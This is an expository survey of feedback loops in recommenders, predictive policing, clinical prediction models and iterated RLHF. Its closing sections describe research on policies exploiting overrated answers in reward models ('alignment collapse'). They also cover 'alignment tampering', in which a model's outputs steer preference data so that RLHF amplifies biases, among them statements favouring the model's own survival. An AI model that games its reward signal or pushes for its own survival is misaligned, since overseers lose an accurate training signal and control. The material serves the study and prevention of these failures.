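More recent simulations seem to disagree about whether recommenders narrow an individual's choices. Using Amazon shopping data, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that the loop made each person's purchases more diverse, while demand across the whole market became concentrated on a few popular products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that individual diversity falls over time in every recommender and data set tested, if people keep following recommendations at the same rate. These findings could both be true, since a recommender may introduce shoppers to products they would never have found alone,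 and the range may still shrink with each round of retraining.

### Recommenders built on language models

Older recommenders score each item in a catalogue. Generative recommenders generate a short sequence of codes that identifies an item, much as a language model generates words. Related items can share codes, so a bias towards one code can affect a whole group of related items.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative and two older recommenders over 15 rounds of choice and retraining. Language models played the shoppers, with 5,000 buying office products and 20,000 buying toys. With the generative recommenders, each shopper's suggestions generally stayed broader and shoppers became alike more slowly. However, the item codes these recommenders produced could still become more concentrated, especially when the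 codes reflected which items the same people had bought rather than what the items were. Larger models preserved more variety.

Each simulated shopper had to pick one item from every list, and its profile always kept the original description of its tastes. The experiment is therefore a better measure of how recommendations narrow what people see than of how they change what people want.

Language models can also enter the loop by writing user profiles or inventing interactions to fill gaps in the training data. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) found that language models used in these ways can amplify the advantage of popular items, introduce false information about users, and gradually polarise what different groups see. By default, its simulation assumes that people consume everything the system recommends, so nobody can correct a mistake by ignoring it. The simulation can instead draw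 only a share α of the new data from recommendations and the remaining 1 − α from people's recorded behaviour. The recorded share resembles the outside reference in the linear model, although an earlier recommender may already have influenced those records.

Chatbots may create a similar loop without recommending any items. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) compares echo chambers in recommenders with a cycle in which language models learn people's opinions and repeat them back.

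### Can old ratings reveal what people wanted?

Researchers set people's true preferences in a simulation, but a real platform has only its records. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) tried to recover people's true preferences from a single table of ratings. They treat the table as the sum of ratings that reflect people's own preferences and ratings that the recommender induced. No one can separate the two without further assumptions, because any rating could belong to either group.

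Their solution assumes that the recommender repeatedly fills gaps in the table according to how similar items are, and that people accept a constant share α of its suggestions. Feedback then amplifies the strongest shared patterns of taste. If a pattern has strength s in people's own preferences, its strength in the recorded ratings is

s / (1 − αs²).

With α = 1, a weak pattern of strength 0.1 barely changes, while one of 0.5 rises to 0.67 and one of 0.9 rises to about 4.7. The method reverses this formula for every pattern. It requires αs² to be below 1, so it assumes that the loop is self-limiting. It also treats people's own preferences as fixed, so it can't detect a taste the recommender created.

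Sinha and colleagues turned the results into a score that roughly indicates what share of ratings the recommender affected. The score was 4 to 5 per cent for a collection of joke ratings gathered without a recommender, 27 per cent for Netflix, and 28 to 38 per cent for three versions of the MovieLens film data. The best test of the score used a music experiment in which only some listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song. It was 15 per cent for those who could and 11 per cent for the rest, so it was higher where there was a known source of influence. This supports comparisons between data sets more than the exact percentages. Sinha and colleagues interpret Netflix's lower score as a sign that its recommender matched people's tastes better than MovieLens's did, but weaker influence could produce the same result.

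### What bots can measure

Researchers often audit real platforms with bots, automated accounts that watch chosen videos and record what the platform recommends next. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots, split equally among six political groups from far left to far right. Each account was new, so that its personalised recommendations would depend on what it had watched. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found a skew towards Republican content in its bots' feeds, and compared those feeds with what engagement figures such as likes and shares would predict.

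Audits have produced conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one study that found a filter bubble on YouTube, especially for right-leaning users, and another, by Ledwich and Zaitsev, that found that recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral channels. Platforms also change their algorithms, so audits from different years may measure different systems.

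Researchers can use bots to detect a filter bubble but not an echo chamber, because bots have no interests that exposure could change. Bots can also test whether a platform's recommendations recover after viewing habits change. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues in which bots with extremist viewing histories switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting the earlier history, so the platform's part of the loop was reversible.

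### What experiments on people found

To test whether recommendations change beliefs, Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants on a website that resembled YouTube. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four suggestions, watching up to five videos in total. Some received two suggestions from each side of the issue, while others received three that matched the slant of the video they had just watched and one that opposed it.

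The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Among conservatives, for example, the liberal share of chosen videos was 12 percentage points lower. The suggestions had close to zero effect on opinions, apart from two small shifts among the many comparisons, both in one of the minimum-wage experiments. These experiments could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 to 0.04 on an opinion scale from 0 to 1. Some estimates of the opening video's effect on moderates were two or three times that size, which is good evidence that the surveys could detect a change. A fourth experiment found no additional effect when a fixed sequence of videos became steadily more extreme.

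This is strong evidence against a large immediate effect on these two issues. It is much weaker evidence against a slow loop, because participants watched for only 23 minutes on average and the recommender never learned from their choices. Suppose each session moved opinion by 0.005, too little for the experiment to detect. Forty sessions would move it by 0.2 if none of the change faded. If a tenth of the accumulated change faded between sessions, the total would never exceed 0.05. The experiment can't distinguish these cases from each other or from no effect, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects over months or years.

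In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment from summer 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on party loyalty or hostility between parties. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on political opinions. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, also found no political effect from switching the algorithm off.

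The accounts that people followed may explain this difference. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. In their chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who had never switched. The chronological feed is a poor outside reference because the algorithm has already influenced what it contains. The difference might also reflect the kind of people who choose each feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they can't rule out the influence of unrecorded ones.

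X's algorithm gave conservative posts a larger share of political content for Democrats as well as for other users. For Democrats the share rose from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent, which made their feeds more politically mixed, but their opinions hardly changed. The overall shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents. This pattern doesn't closely match the echo chamber in Jiang and colleagues' model, where exposure strengthens each person's existing interests.

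Gauthier and colleagues observed part of a loop, since the algorithm changed whom people followed, which changed what they would see later. But they measured opinions only once after the switch, so they can't tell whether the effect was still growing. Their design would also miss changes in the algorithm itself. If X trains its ranking model on all its users, a few thousand participants can barely influence it, and everyone on the algorithmic feed gets the same model. Detecting these changes would require a separate model for each group, trained only on that group's behaviour, and repeated surveys over many rounds of retraining.

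## What if a system's decisions settle which outcomes get recorded?

A recommender can change what people want, but a feedback loop can form even when nobody's preferences change. Someone acts on a system's prediction, the action determines which outcomes are recorded, and the next model learns from that record. For example, an employer finds out how well applicants perform only if it hires them, and the authorities find out whether prisoners reoffend only after releasing them. The gaps in such records are not random, because earlier predictions helped create them.

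### How patrols can end up in one district

Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this process as an urn of coloured balls, each standing for a recorded incident in district A or district B. Every day a police officer draws a ball at random, patrols that ball's district, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers an incident there, they add another ball for that district. Ensign and colleagues assume that the officer discovers crime at its true rate, so the individual observations are unbiased. The record still becomes inaccurate because nobody looks for crime in the other district that day.

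The aim is to patrol each district in proportion to its crime. If both districts have the same crime rate, the split of patrols eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and the starting record. With one ball for each district at the start, every final split is equally likely. With 609 balls for A and 379 for B, A's long-run share of patrols will probably be within about three percentage points of 62 per cent. The initial imbalance stays the same on average because the loop gain is 1.

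Any difference in crime rates sets off a runaway feedback loop. Suppose a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of discovering an incident in A and an 11 per cent chance in B. B should then get 52.4 per cent of patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually gets all of them.

How long this takes depends on how quickly the police discard old records. In a simplified calculation using average rates, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10 per cent a year if the police divide each year's patrols according to the previous year's discoveries alone. From an even start, B gets 52.4 per cent of patrols after one year, which is the correct share, but 72 per cent after ten years, 92 per cent after 25 and 99 per cent after 50. If the police instead keep every record and start with 100 incidents in each district, B's share reaches 60 per cent only after about 14,000 more discoveries, and 90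 per cent after more than three trillion. Keeping old records therefore makes the runaway harmlessly slow when crime rates are nearly equal, but it also preserves any imbalance in the original record.

That imbalance can be large. Ensign and colleagues used data on drug crime in Oakland, California, from an earlier study by Lum and Isaac. The district with the most police records had 609 recorded incidents and a randomly chosen one had 7, although estimates based on a health survey put their drug use at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. At those rates, the first district should have received 61 per cent of the patrols shared between the two, but it ended up with all of them in simulations that deleted each ball with a probability of 1 per cent per round.

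PredPol, a commercial program, treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, with each one temporarily raising the expected rate in the same area. In year-long simulations, its predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct ratio. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an investigation which found that the real PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. That pattern is consistent with a feedback loop, but biased starting records could produce it without one.

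### Correcting for where the police looked

The police can correct the data because they know where they sent their patrols. If 90 per cent of patrols go to B, the police can discard each incident discovered in B with 90 per cent probability and each incident discovered in A with 10 per cent probability. Out of 1,000 patrols, the 900 in B discover 99 incidents on average and the 100 in A discover 10. After discarding, about 9.9 remain from B and 9 from A, which is the correct ratio of 11 to 10. The police could also keep every incident and divide its weight by its district's share of patrols, a standard correction in surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others. In simulations, discarding incidents brought both the urn and PredPol close to the correct ratio, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

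Neither correction works for a district that nobody patrols, and the estimate is unreliable for a district with very few patrols. The method therefore needs some random patrols in places where the software predicts little crime. These patrols leave fewer officers for places with more crime, and they expose more residents to stops and arrests in order to improve the data.

### Crimes that residents report

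The basic urn leaves out crimes that residents report, which the police can learn about wherever they patrol. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both reflect true crime rates, the loop no longer runs away. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6 per cent of patrols, only slightly above the correct 52.4 per cent. Of the two Oakland districts with the most records, the busier one gets about 60 per cent instead of 56.7 per cent. Ensign and colleagues stress that the remaining error is larger when crime rates differ more, which is also when prediction is most useful.

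This result depends on accurate reporting, and the paper cites considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If residents of A report only half as many incidents as the formula assumes, A gets 30 per cent of patrols when 47.6 per cent would be correct. An outside reference must therefore be accurate as well as independent, or the loop will settle close to the reference's incorrect value.

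The urn model also assumes that patrols don't prevent crime. In medicine, the usual reason to predict an outcome is to prevent it, and preventing it creates a different feedback loop.

### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

Suppose 1,000 intensive care patients share a pattern of test results, and 400 of them would die without extra treatment. A model predicts this 40 per cent risk, so doctors treat all 1,000, and only 200 die. In the hospital's latest records, patients with the pattern now have a 20 per cent death rate, and a model retrained on those records alone will predict that risk for similar patients. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 30 per cent, they will stop treating this group, and 400 in every 1,000 will die. The next retraining will raise the prediction to 40 per cent again, and treatment will resume. Each model accurately describes the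 records it was trained on, but every second group of patients misses a treatment that works.

In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue that when hospitals use prognostic models to change outcomes, their success can disrupt the association between warning signs and outcomes. The better the model and the treatment work, the faster the model appears to deteriorate. Lenert and colleagues therefore doubt that refitting a model to new data is always the best response, and propose modelling the treatments together with the outcome.

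A model's success can also make it look inaccurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If doctors respond in time with fluids and hydrocortisone, blood pressure may never fall, and the model will seem to have overestimated the risk. The hospital may then abandon a model that was helping its patients.

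The feedback has the opposite effect when a prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment. In another hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model estimates a 9 per cent chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. They die without ECMO, and the retrained model lowers the estimate to zero. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's own records will contain no evidence of this because these patients never receive it.

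A model like this can do harm while appearing accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, set out exactly when a single deployment has this effect. They also find that when a model gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, this may be a sign of benefit. Accuracy after deployment is therefore a poor measure of whether a model helps.

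### Retraining in a simulated hospital

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) estimated the size of the problem in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* by running simulations based on the records of 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one simulation, they divided intensive care records into ten periods, trained a model on the first to predict deaths, and applied it to the second. For a chosen share of the deaths the model correctly predicted, they changed the recorded outcome to survival, as if doctors had acted on the warning. They then retrained the model and repeated the process.

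A 2023 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* set each model's threshold to catch 90 per cent of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raised no alarm. When warnings prevented 5 per cent of the correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining lowered specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 in every 100 survivors. Performance roughly stabilised after two or three rounds, which suggests that the loop is self-limiting. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the loss of specificity after one retraining as 9 to 39 per cent.

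This is a large effect for so few prevented deaths, and neglect may explain part of it. The main simulations also assume that a warning system leads to some neglect, so 1 per cent of the patients it correctly classes as safe die after all. If 10 per cent of patients would otherwise die and the model raises no alarm for half of the survivors, neglect changes about as many outcomes as the prevented deaths do. Deaths among patients who look healthy also lower specificity especially sharply, because the model can catch them only by raising alarms for many other low-risk patients. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining impairs a model even without neglect, but their headline figures combine the two effects.

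One model can also damage the signal another relies on. In a second simulation, doctors first used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to death. When half of its correct warnings led to successful prevention, 185 of the 404 deaths linked to kidney injury were changed to survivals in the data for a new mortality model. The new model's specificity was 0.54, compared with 0.63 without the earlier model.

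Vaid and colleagues tested two repairs, and neither fully restored performance. One gave the model an added input showing whether doctors had acted on an earlier warning about the patient, but models tended to rely too heavily on it. The other removed patients whose doctors had acted on a warning from the training data, which made examples of the predicted outcome even rarer. Both repairs require a record of which warnings doctors acted on. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking affected patients promptly. A hospital that doesn't keep this record at the time may later be unable to tell which outcomes its models influenced.

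### What would have happened without treatment?

Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, a reply to Lenert and colleagues, that adding treatments to a model is not enough. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know the patient's risk without treatment, which is a causal question. In the earlier example, suppose doctors treat 900 of the 1,000 patients, and 180 of those treated and 40 of the 100 untreated die. The overall death rate is 22 per cent, but the risk without treatment is 40 per cent.

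This comparison works only if the treated and untreated patients are alike. Doctors may have left some patients untreated because they looked healthier, or because they seemed too ill to benefit. Statistical methods can correct for such differences if the records contain the relevant information. Sperrin and colleagues call the resulting estimate a "treatment-naive" prediction, but Balcarcel and colleagues use the same term for models that ignore the effects of treatment, an approach they consider the least desirable.

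Random selection makes the groups comparable, but leaving 100 patients untreated in this example would lead to about 20 more deaths. That would be indefensible once doctors know the treatment works. A less harmful approach is to withhold the model's warnings from a randomly chosen group while leaving their doctors free to treat them as usual. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole units, hospitals or teams to work with or without the model. The trial measures whether the model helps, and the group without it also provides records that the model has not influenced. But such trials are often expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

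The ethical problem also returns if the warnings prove effective. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review from January 2026, describes a randomised trial of CONCERN, an early-warning system that draws on nurses' records. The results, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, suggest that the system reduced mortality by 35.6 per cent. If other hospitals can expect a similar benefit, keeping a permanent group of patients without the warnings would be very hard to justify. Yet a model retrained only where doctors use the warnings would learn from records in which many of the predicted deaths never happened.

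Hospitals can't avoid this choice by never updating their models, because patients and medical practice change too. *Validation is not enough*, a paper from July 2026, criticises the common practice of treating a good result on past data as evidence that a model will remain reliable in use. But updating models frequently can introduce new biases, and Balcarcel and colleagues found little evidence or guidance on how to do it.

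### A controller that leaves its training data behind

A frozen model can also fail because its own actions lead to situations that its training data did not cover. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, October 2026) analyses this problem in neural networks that help to control machines. Engineers often have to collect training data while an existing controller keeps the machine stable. Once the network starts to act as well, the machine passes through different states. Lippi calls the resulting loss of performance the action error.

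The main theorem covers small deviations in a machine that the existing controller still keeps stable. In a one-dimensional version, errors in the network push the machine off course by an amount d at each step, and a fraction g of any deviation remains at the next step. The deviation then settles at d/(1 − g). This is the same formula as in the linear model of loop gain, but here the error is in the machine's movement, not its training data. The extra cost is roughly half the squared deviation multiplied by the curvature of the cost. Lippi's conclusion that any deviation must reduce performance is slightly too strong, because the assumptions allow zero curvature in some directions.

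Lippi also simulated a joint with a force that grows with the cube of its displacement. Lippi trained the network on 150 samples of small movements, in which this force was negligible, then used it to help control large ones. Without further learning, the joint's movement diverged in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, the average squared tracking error was 0.122, compared with 0.204 for the existing controller alone and 0.004 for a network that kept learning in small, limited steps. Learning quickly without that limit raised the error to 19.3. Because Lippi changed the task as well as deploying the network, the experiment can't show how much of the failure came from the network's own actions.

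Continued learning helped here, whereas retraining did damage in the simulated hospital, because the two systems get different feedback. The controller can compare the joint's actual position with the desired one at every step, whatever it has just done. A hospital that treats a patient has no record of what would have happened without treatment.

A network that controls a joint well can hold it so still that the data contain too little movement for the network to learn how the joint responds. Lippi calls this the identifiability trap. Engineers can add deliberate movements for the network to learn from, much as the police could add random patrols. But in an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears, those movements could injure the wearer.

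## What if a model writes the examples its judge learns from?

A hospital's treatment decisions determine which outcomes its next model can learn from. In RLHF, the policy similarly influences its reward model by writing the answers that people compare. If developers freeze the reward model, true quality improves only for an initial period, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. Retraining it on the policy's latest answers has a different drawback, because the policy then determines what the reward model learns about.

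*Rethinking AI Alignment*, a position paper, blames the first option, arguing that compressing human values into fixed scores plausibly explains why current systems still produce false and harmful output. The second option, iterated RLHF, repeats the comparisons and the training of both the reward model and the policy in every round. Experiments have found that this loop can repair a reward model's errors but can also preserve them.

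### The part of the gradient that training leaves out

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. Training follows a gradient, which is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the objective fastest. Write θ for the policy's parameters, φ for the reward model's, and J(θ, φ) for the policy's average reward minus the usual divergence penalty. If retraining on the answers of policy θ produces the reward model φ*(θ), then the policy's full objective is

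F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

Here θ appears twice, because it affects both the answers and the reward model that scores them. The chain rule therefore splits the gradient in two:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. Standard methods use only this term. The second, the parameter-steering term, multiplies the policy's effect on the next reward model by that reward model's effect on the policy's score.

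To work out what steering means for a single answer, Gauthier and colleagues use influence functions, a statistical tool for measuring how much one training example affects a fitted model. For answer y to prompt x, the influence is

I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y),

where ∇ℓ is the slope of the reward model's loss on that answer and H is the curvature of its total loss, both with respect to φ. The formula gives the direction and rate at which φ would move if the answer counted for slightly more in training. High curvature holds φ in place and makes the influence small.

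Now let g be the average slope of the reward with respect to φ over all the policy's answers. Ordinary training would follow the full gradient if it replaced the reward r(x, y) with the effective reward

r(x, y) + g · I(x, y).

The added part is how much the policy's average reward would change if this answer were given more weight in retraining. That reward would rise whether the reward model became more accurate or merely more generous, so whether this kind of foresight is safe in general is a separate question.

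### How a loop can settle on a poor answer

A one-dimensional example shows why the missing term can matter. It is simplified from a case that Gauthier and colleagues analyse mathematically. Suppose an answer is a single number y, such as its level of detail, and its true quality is 10·exp(−0.3(y − 2)²), which peaks at 10 when y = 2. The reward model can learn only a straight line through zero, r = wy. The policy maximises wy − 0.1y², where 0.1y² stands in for the divergence penalty, so it always chooses y = 5w. After each answer, the reward model adjusts w to bring its prediction closer to the answer's true quality.

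If y starts low and the adjustments are small, the process settles at y ≈ 3.96, where true quality is only 3.1. The reward model predicts the quality of this answer exactly, so checking the newest answers would show no error. The ordinary gradient is zero, so training stops there. But if the reward model refits its line to each new answer, the parameter-steering term is about −4.5, because a lower y would get a better label, which would make the line steeper. A policy that followed the full gradient would end just below y = 2.

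Gauthier and colleagues call the failure they attribute to the missing term "alignment collapse". The policy exploits answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the errors. In the case they analyse mathematically, the loop is self-limiting and settles in the wrong place, although the name suggests a runaway loop.

The labels in this example are accurate, but a straight line cannot represent a peak, so the reward model can match the latest answer only by being wrong about others. Gauthier and colleagues also describe a less tidy version, in which retraining corrects one overestimate, but by then the policy has moved to another part of the range that the training data cover poorly.

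The general formula assumes that the reward model's loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points in one of their experiments with a small neural network, and it failed at all of them. At most of those points, a simpler approximation to the steering term still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula. The derivation therefore explains a possible mechanism but does not prove that large reward models behave this way.

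### Does foresight help in practice?

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximate steering term to the reward. The exact term requires inverting an enormous matrix. FPO instead considers only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. When the reward model learns from direct ratings, this gives

corrected score = r − γ · s · (r − U),

where U is the answer's true quality, s measures how strongly training on the answer shifts its score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Overrated answers lose points and underrated ones gain them.

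This formula includes U, the true quality that the reward model is supposed to estimate. If γs = 1, the corrected score equals U. In one of the experiments by Gauthier and colleagues, an answer consists of 50 numbers, only three of which affect its quality, and the reward model is again linear. Standard training exploited the other 47 numbers, while FPO ended close to the best answer. At that answer, however, γs is 1.2, so the correction does more than replace the reward model's score with the true quality, and the result is therefore weak evidence about foresight.

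In a second experiment, each answer is ten numbers, and the reward model is a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent examples. Standard training first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away, but FPO, which again had access to true quality, reached the best answer. Gauthier and colleagues then changed the reward model instead of the policy's objective. Widening its layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Increasing the number of recent examples it trained on from one to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping every past example let standard training approach the best answer. They conclude that collapse is more likely when the reward model has too little capacity to represent true quality. This problem is easy to fix when quality has a single peak, but much harder to rule out when the reward model must represent human preferences.

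The third experiment ran for 500 steps with a language model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. At each step, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest selection score. The reward model then learned from comparing that answer with a reference answer from a frozen copy of the starting model. The frozen copy also supplied the "true" preferences, rating each answer by the probability it assigned to the words.

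One version of FPO used these true preferences to correct the selection scores. The other, called lookahead, estimated the correction from recent changes in the reward model. If the latest update had reduced an answer's lead over the reference answer, the reward model had probably been overrating that answer. The estimated correction had the right sign about 93 per cent of the time.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the trained models on the 817 prompts of TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the answers in pairs, with no labels showing which method had produced them.

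| Comparison | Wins for first | Wins for second | Ties | First's win rate, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences v. standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO v. standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences v. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead version is the fairer test because developers don't have true preferences for every candidate answer. Its advantage over standard training is small and uncertain. If the two methods were equally good, lookahead would have a lead at least this large about 2.9 per cent of the time. Counting equally large leads for standard training raises that figure to 5.7 per cent, just above the conventional 5 per cent threshold. Each method was also trained only once, so these figures account for chance differences between questions but not between training runs.

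The first version's larger advantage may come from information that standard training lacked when it chose among candidates. It may also come from staying close to the starting model, since the "true" preferences favoured answers to which that model assigned high probability. The comparisons don't include the starting model, so they can't show whether any of the three methods improved on it. Gauthier and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

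### When good answers carry a bad habit

Even a reward model with plenty of capacity can learn to reward the wrong thing from accurate comparisons, because the labels don't record why an answer won. Hahm and colleagues use the term alignment tampering for cases in which a policy's own answers shape the preference data so that RLHF amplifies an undesired behaviour. This can happen without the policy being aware of its training, as long as its better answers share a feature that nobody asked for.

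Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained this correlation into a model. They used GPT-4.1-mini to write biased examples, which were accurate, safe and full of the word "AI", and unbiased examples, which avoided the word but were unhelpful and told the user to do harmful things. Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned to produce both kinds when a prompt contained "can you". It used "AI" in 42.4 per cent of its answers to those prompts and 11.8 per cent of its answers to others.

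They then ran an ordinary RLHF pipeline. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the top-ranked and bottom-ranked answers to each prompt became a training pair. Only the top-ranked answer contained "AI" in 41.2 per cent of pairs, and only the bottom-ranked answer did in 0.12 per cent.

When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers that differed mainly in whether they contained the word "AI", it preferred the version without the word 79.4 per cent of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings preferred the version with the word 76.9 per cent of the time in a similar test.

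The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.194 to 1.00 under reinforcement learning, and also reached 1.00 with a direct alignment method. Best-of-16 selection raised it from 0.20 to 0.60. The optimiser was also selecting for quality, so the answers improved at the same time. A developer who looked only at average quality would have thought the training had succeeded.

Hahm and colleagues also asked 20 people each to choose the best and worst answers to 50 prompts. Only the best answer contained the word in 36.1 per cent of the 993 usable cases, and only the worst contained it in 1.3 per cent. The imbalance therefore did not depend on using a language model as the judge.

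Further controls varied the strength of the link between the word and quality.

| Link between "AI" and quality | Only the winner contains it | Only the loser contains it | Effect of best-of-16 selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41.2% of pairs | 0.12% | Share rises from 20% to 60% |
| Weak | 22.6% | 0.66% | Share rises from 11.0% to 33.2% |
| Negligible | 5.7% | 9.2% | No increase |

The amplification disappears without the correlation. The trigger phrase was unnecessary, since a model trained to link the word with quality on all prompts still went from 45.4 to 97.2 per cent under best-of-16 selection. The same method amplified nine more serious biases, including sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Nike, and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

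### Damage to the signal or ordinary selection?

These results combine two mechanisms. The reward model learns to favour the word, which damages the signal. But any optimiser that selects good answers from this policy will also select for the word, even if its reward model is sound.

Hahm and colleagues demonstrated the second mechanism with four reward models that had not been trained on the policy's answers. In matched pairs, these models gave the higher score to the answer containing "AI" only 13 to 30 per cent of the time. Best-of-N selection using these models still made the word more common, because the policy's good answers contained it and its bad ones usually didn't. An independent reward model cannot separate two features that the policy always produces together.

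To isolate the first mechanism, they trained reward models on the biased comparisons, then used those reward models to optimise two ordinary models that lacked the built-in correlation. At the point where each model's answers were judged best, the word's frequency had risen from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other. The damaged signal therefore causes harm by itself, though much less than in the main experiment. This comparison is rough because the models differ.

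A little contamination may be enough to cause amplification. When Hahm and colleagues mixed lopsided pairs into a standard preference dataset at a 5 per cent share, best-of-N selection amplified the word about as much as it did with the original data.

Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether ordinary training produces harmful correlations of this kind. Their unbiased examples gave dangerous advice, so the quality gap was far wider than one would expect between, say, answers that mention a brand and answers that don't. The weak-link experiment shows that a small gap can be enough, but they built that gap in too. Some evidence suggests that correlations can also arise naturally. Hahm and colleagues cite Fulay and others, who found that reward models trained to prefer truthful statements can show political bias.

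### Evidence that retraining repairs the reward model

The most direct test of iterated RLHF is more encouraging. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. In each round, a separate reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled pairs of the policy's latest answers to 1,000 instructions.

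In the first round, true quality rose and then collapsed as the policy moved far from its starting point, the same pattern seen with frozen reward models. By the fourth round, true quality stayed well above the level it had collapsed to in the first round, even when the policy moved far from its starting point. The gap between the reward model's scores and the true scores narrowed with each round, although most of the gains had come by the third. Some over-optimisation remained under every method. Far from the starting model, the spread of the reward model's scores still differed from that of the true scores, even where the averages looked close.

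The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and resetting the policy to its starting point before optimising it again. Training on only the latest comparisons also improved on the first round, but by less. Larger reward models did better than smaller ones, which fits Gauthier and colleagues' finding about capacity.

When the policy instead continued from where the previous round ended, it over-optimised again in the second round and failed to recover. Its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's answers becoming less varied. Starting each round from a blend of the old and new policies worked better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

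Damage can pass from one round to the next through the policy itself or through the preference data. This comparison separates the two, because if the policy is returned to its starting point, bad habits can survive only through the preference data. DeepSeek's iterative recipe allows both, so it resembles the weaker designs in this experiment, although results from such small models may not hold for larger ones.

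### Why the experiments disagree

Hahm and colleagues also tried iterated RLHF, using much the same recipe as Wolf and colleagues. They kept all past comparisons and reset the policy each round. The word "AI" spread as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth. By then, quality was also improving more slowly.

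| Experiment | Comparisons or examples kept | Policy at the start of each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, small network | 50 most recent | Continues | Drifts away from the best answer |
| Hahm and colleagues, iterated | All | Reset, with the built-in correlation | Bias spreads for several rounds, then subsides |
| Wolf and colleagues, best design | All | Reset | Quality improves, mostly by round three |
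| Wolf and colleagues, weakest design | A sample from every round | Continues | Fails to recover |

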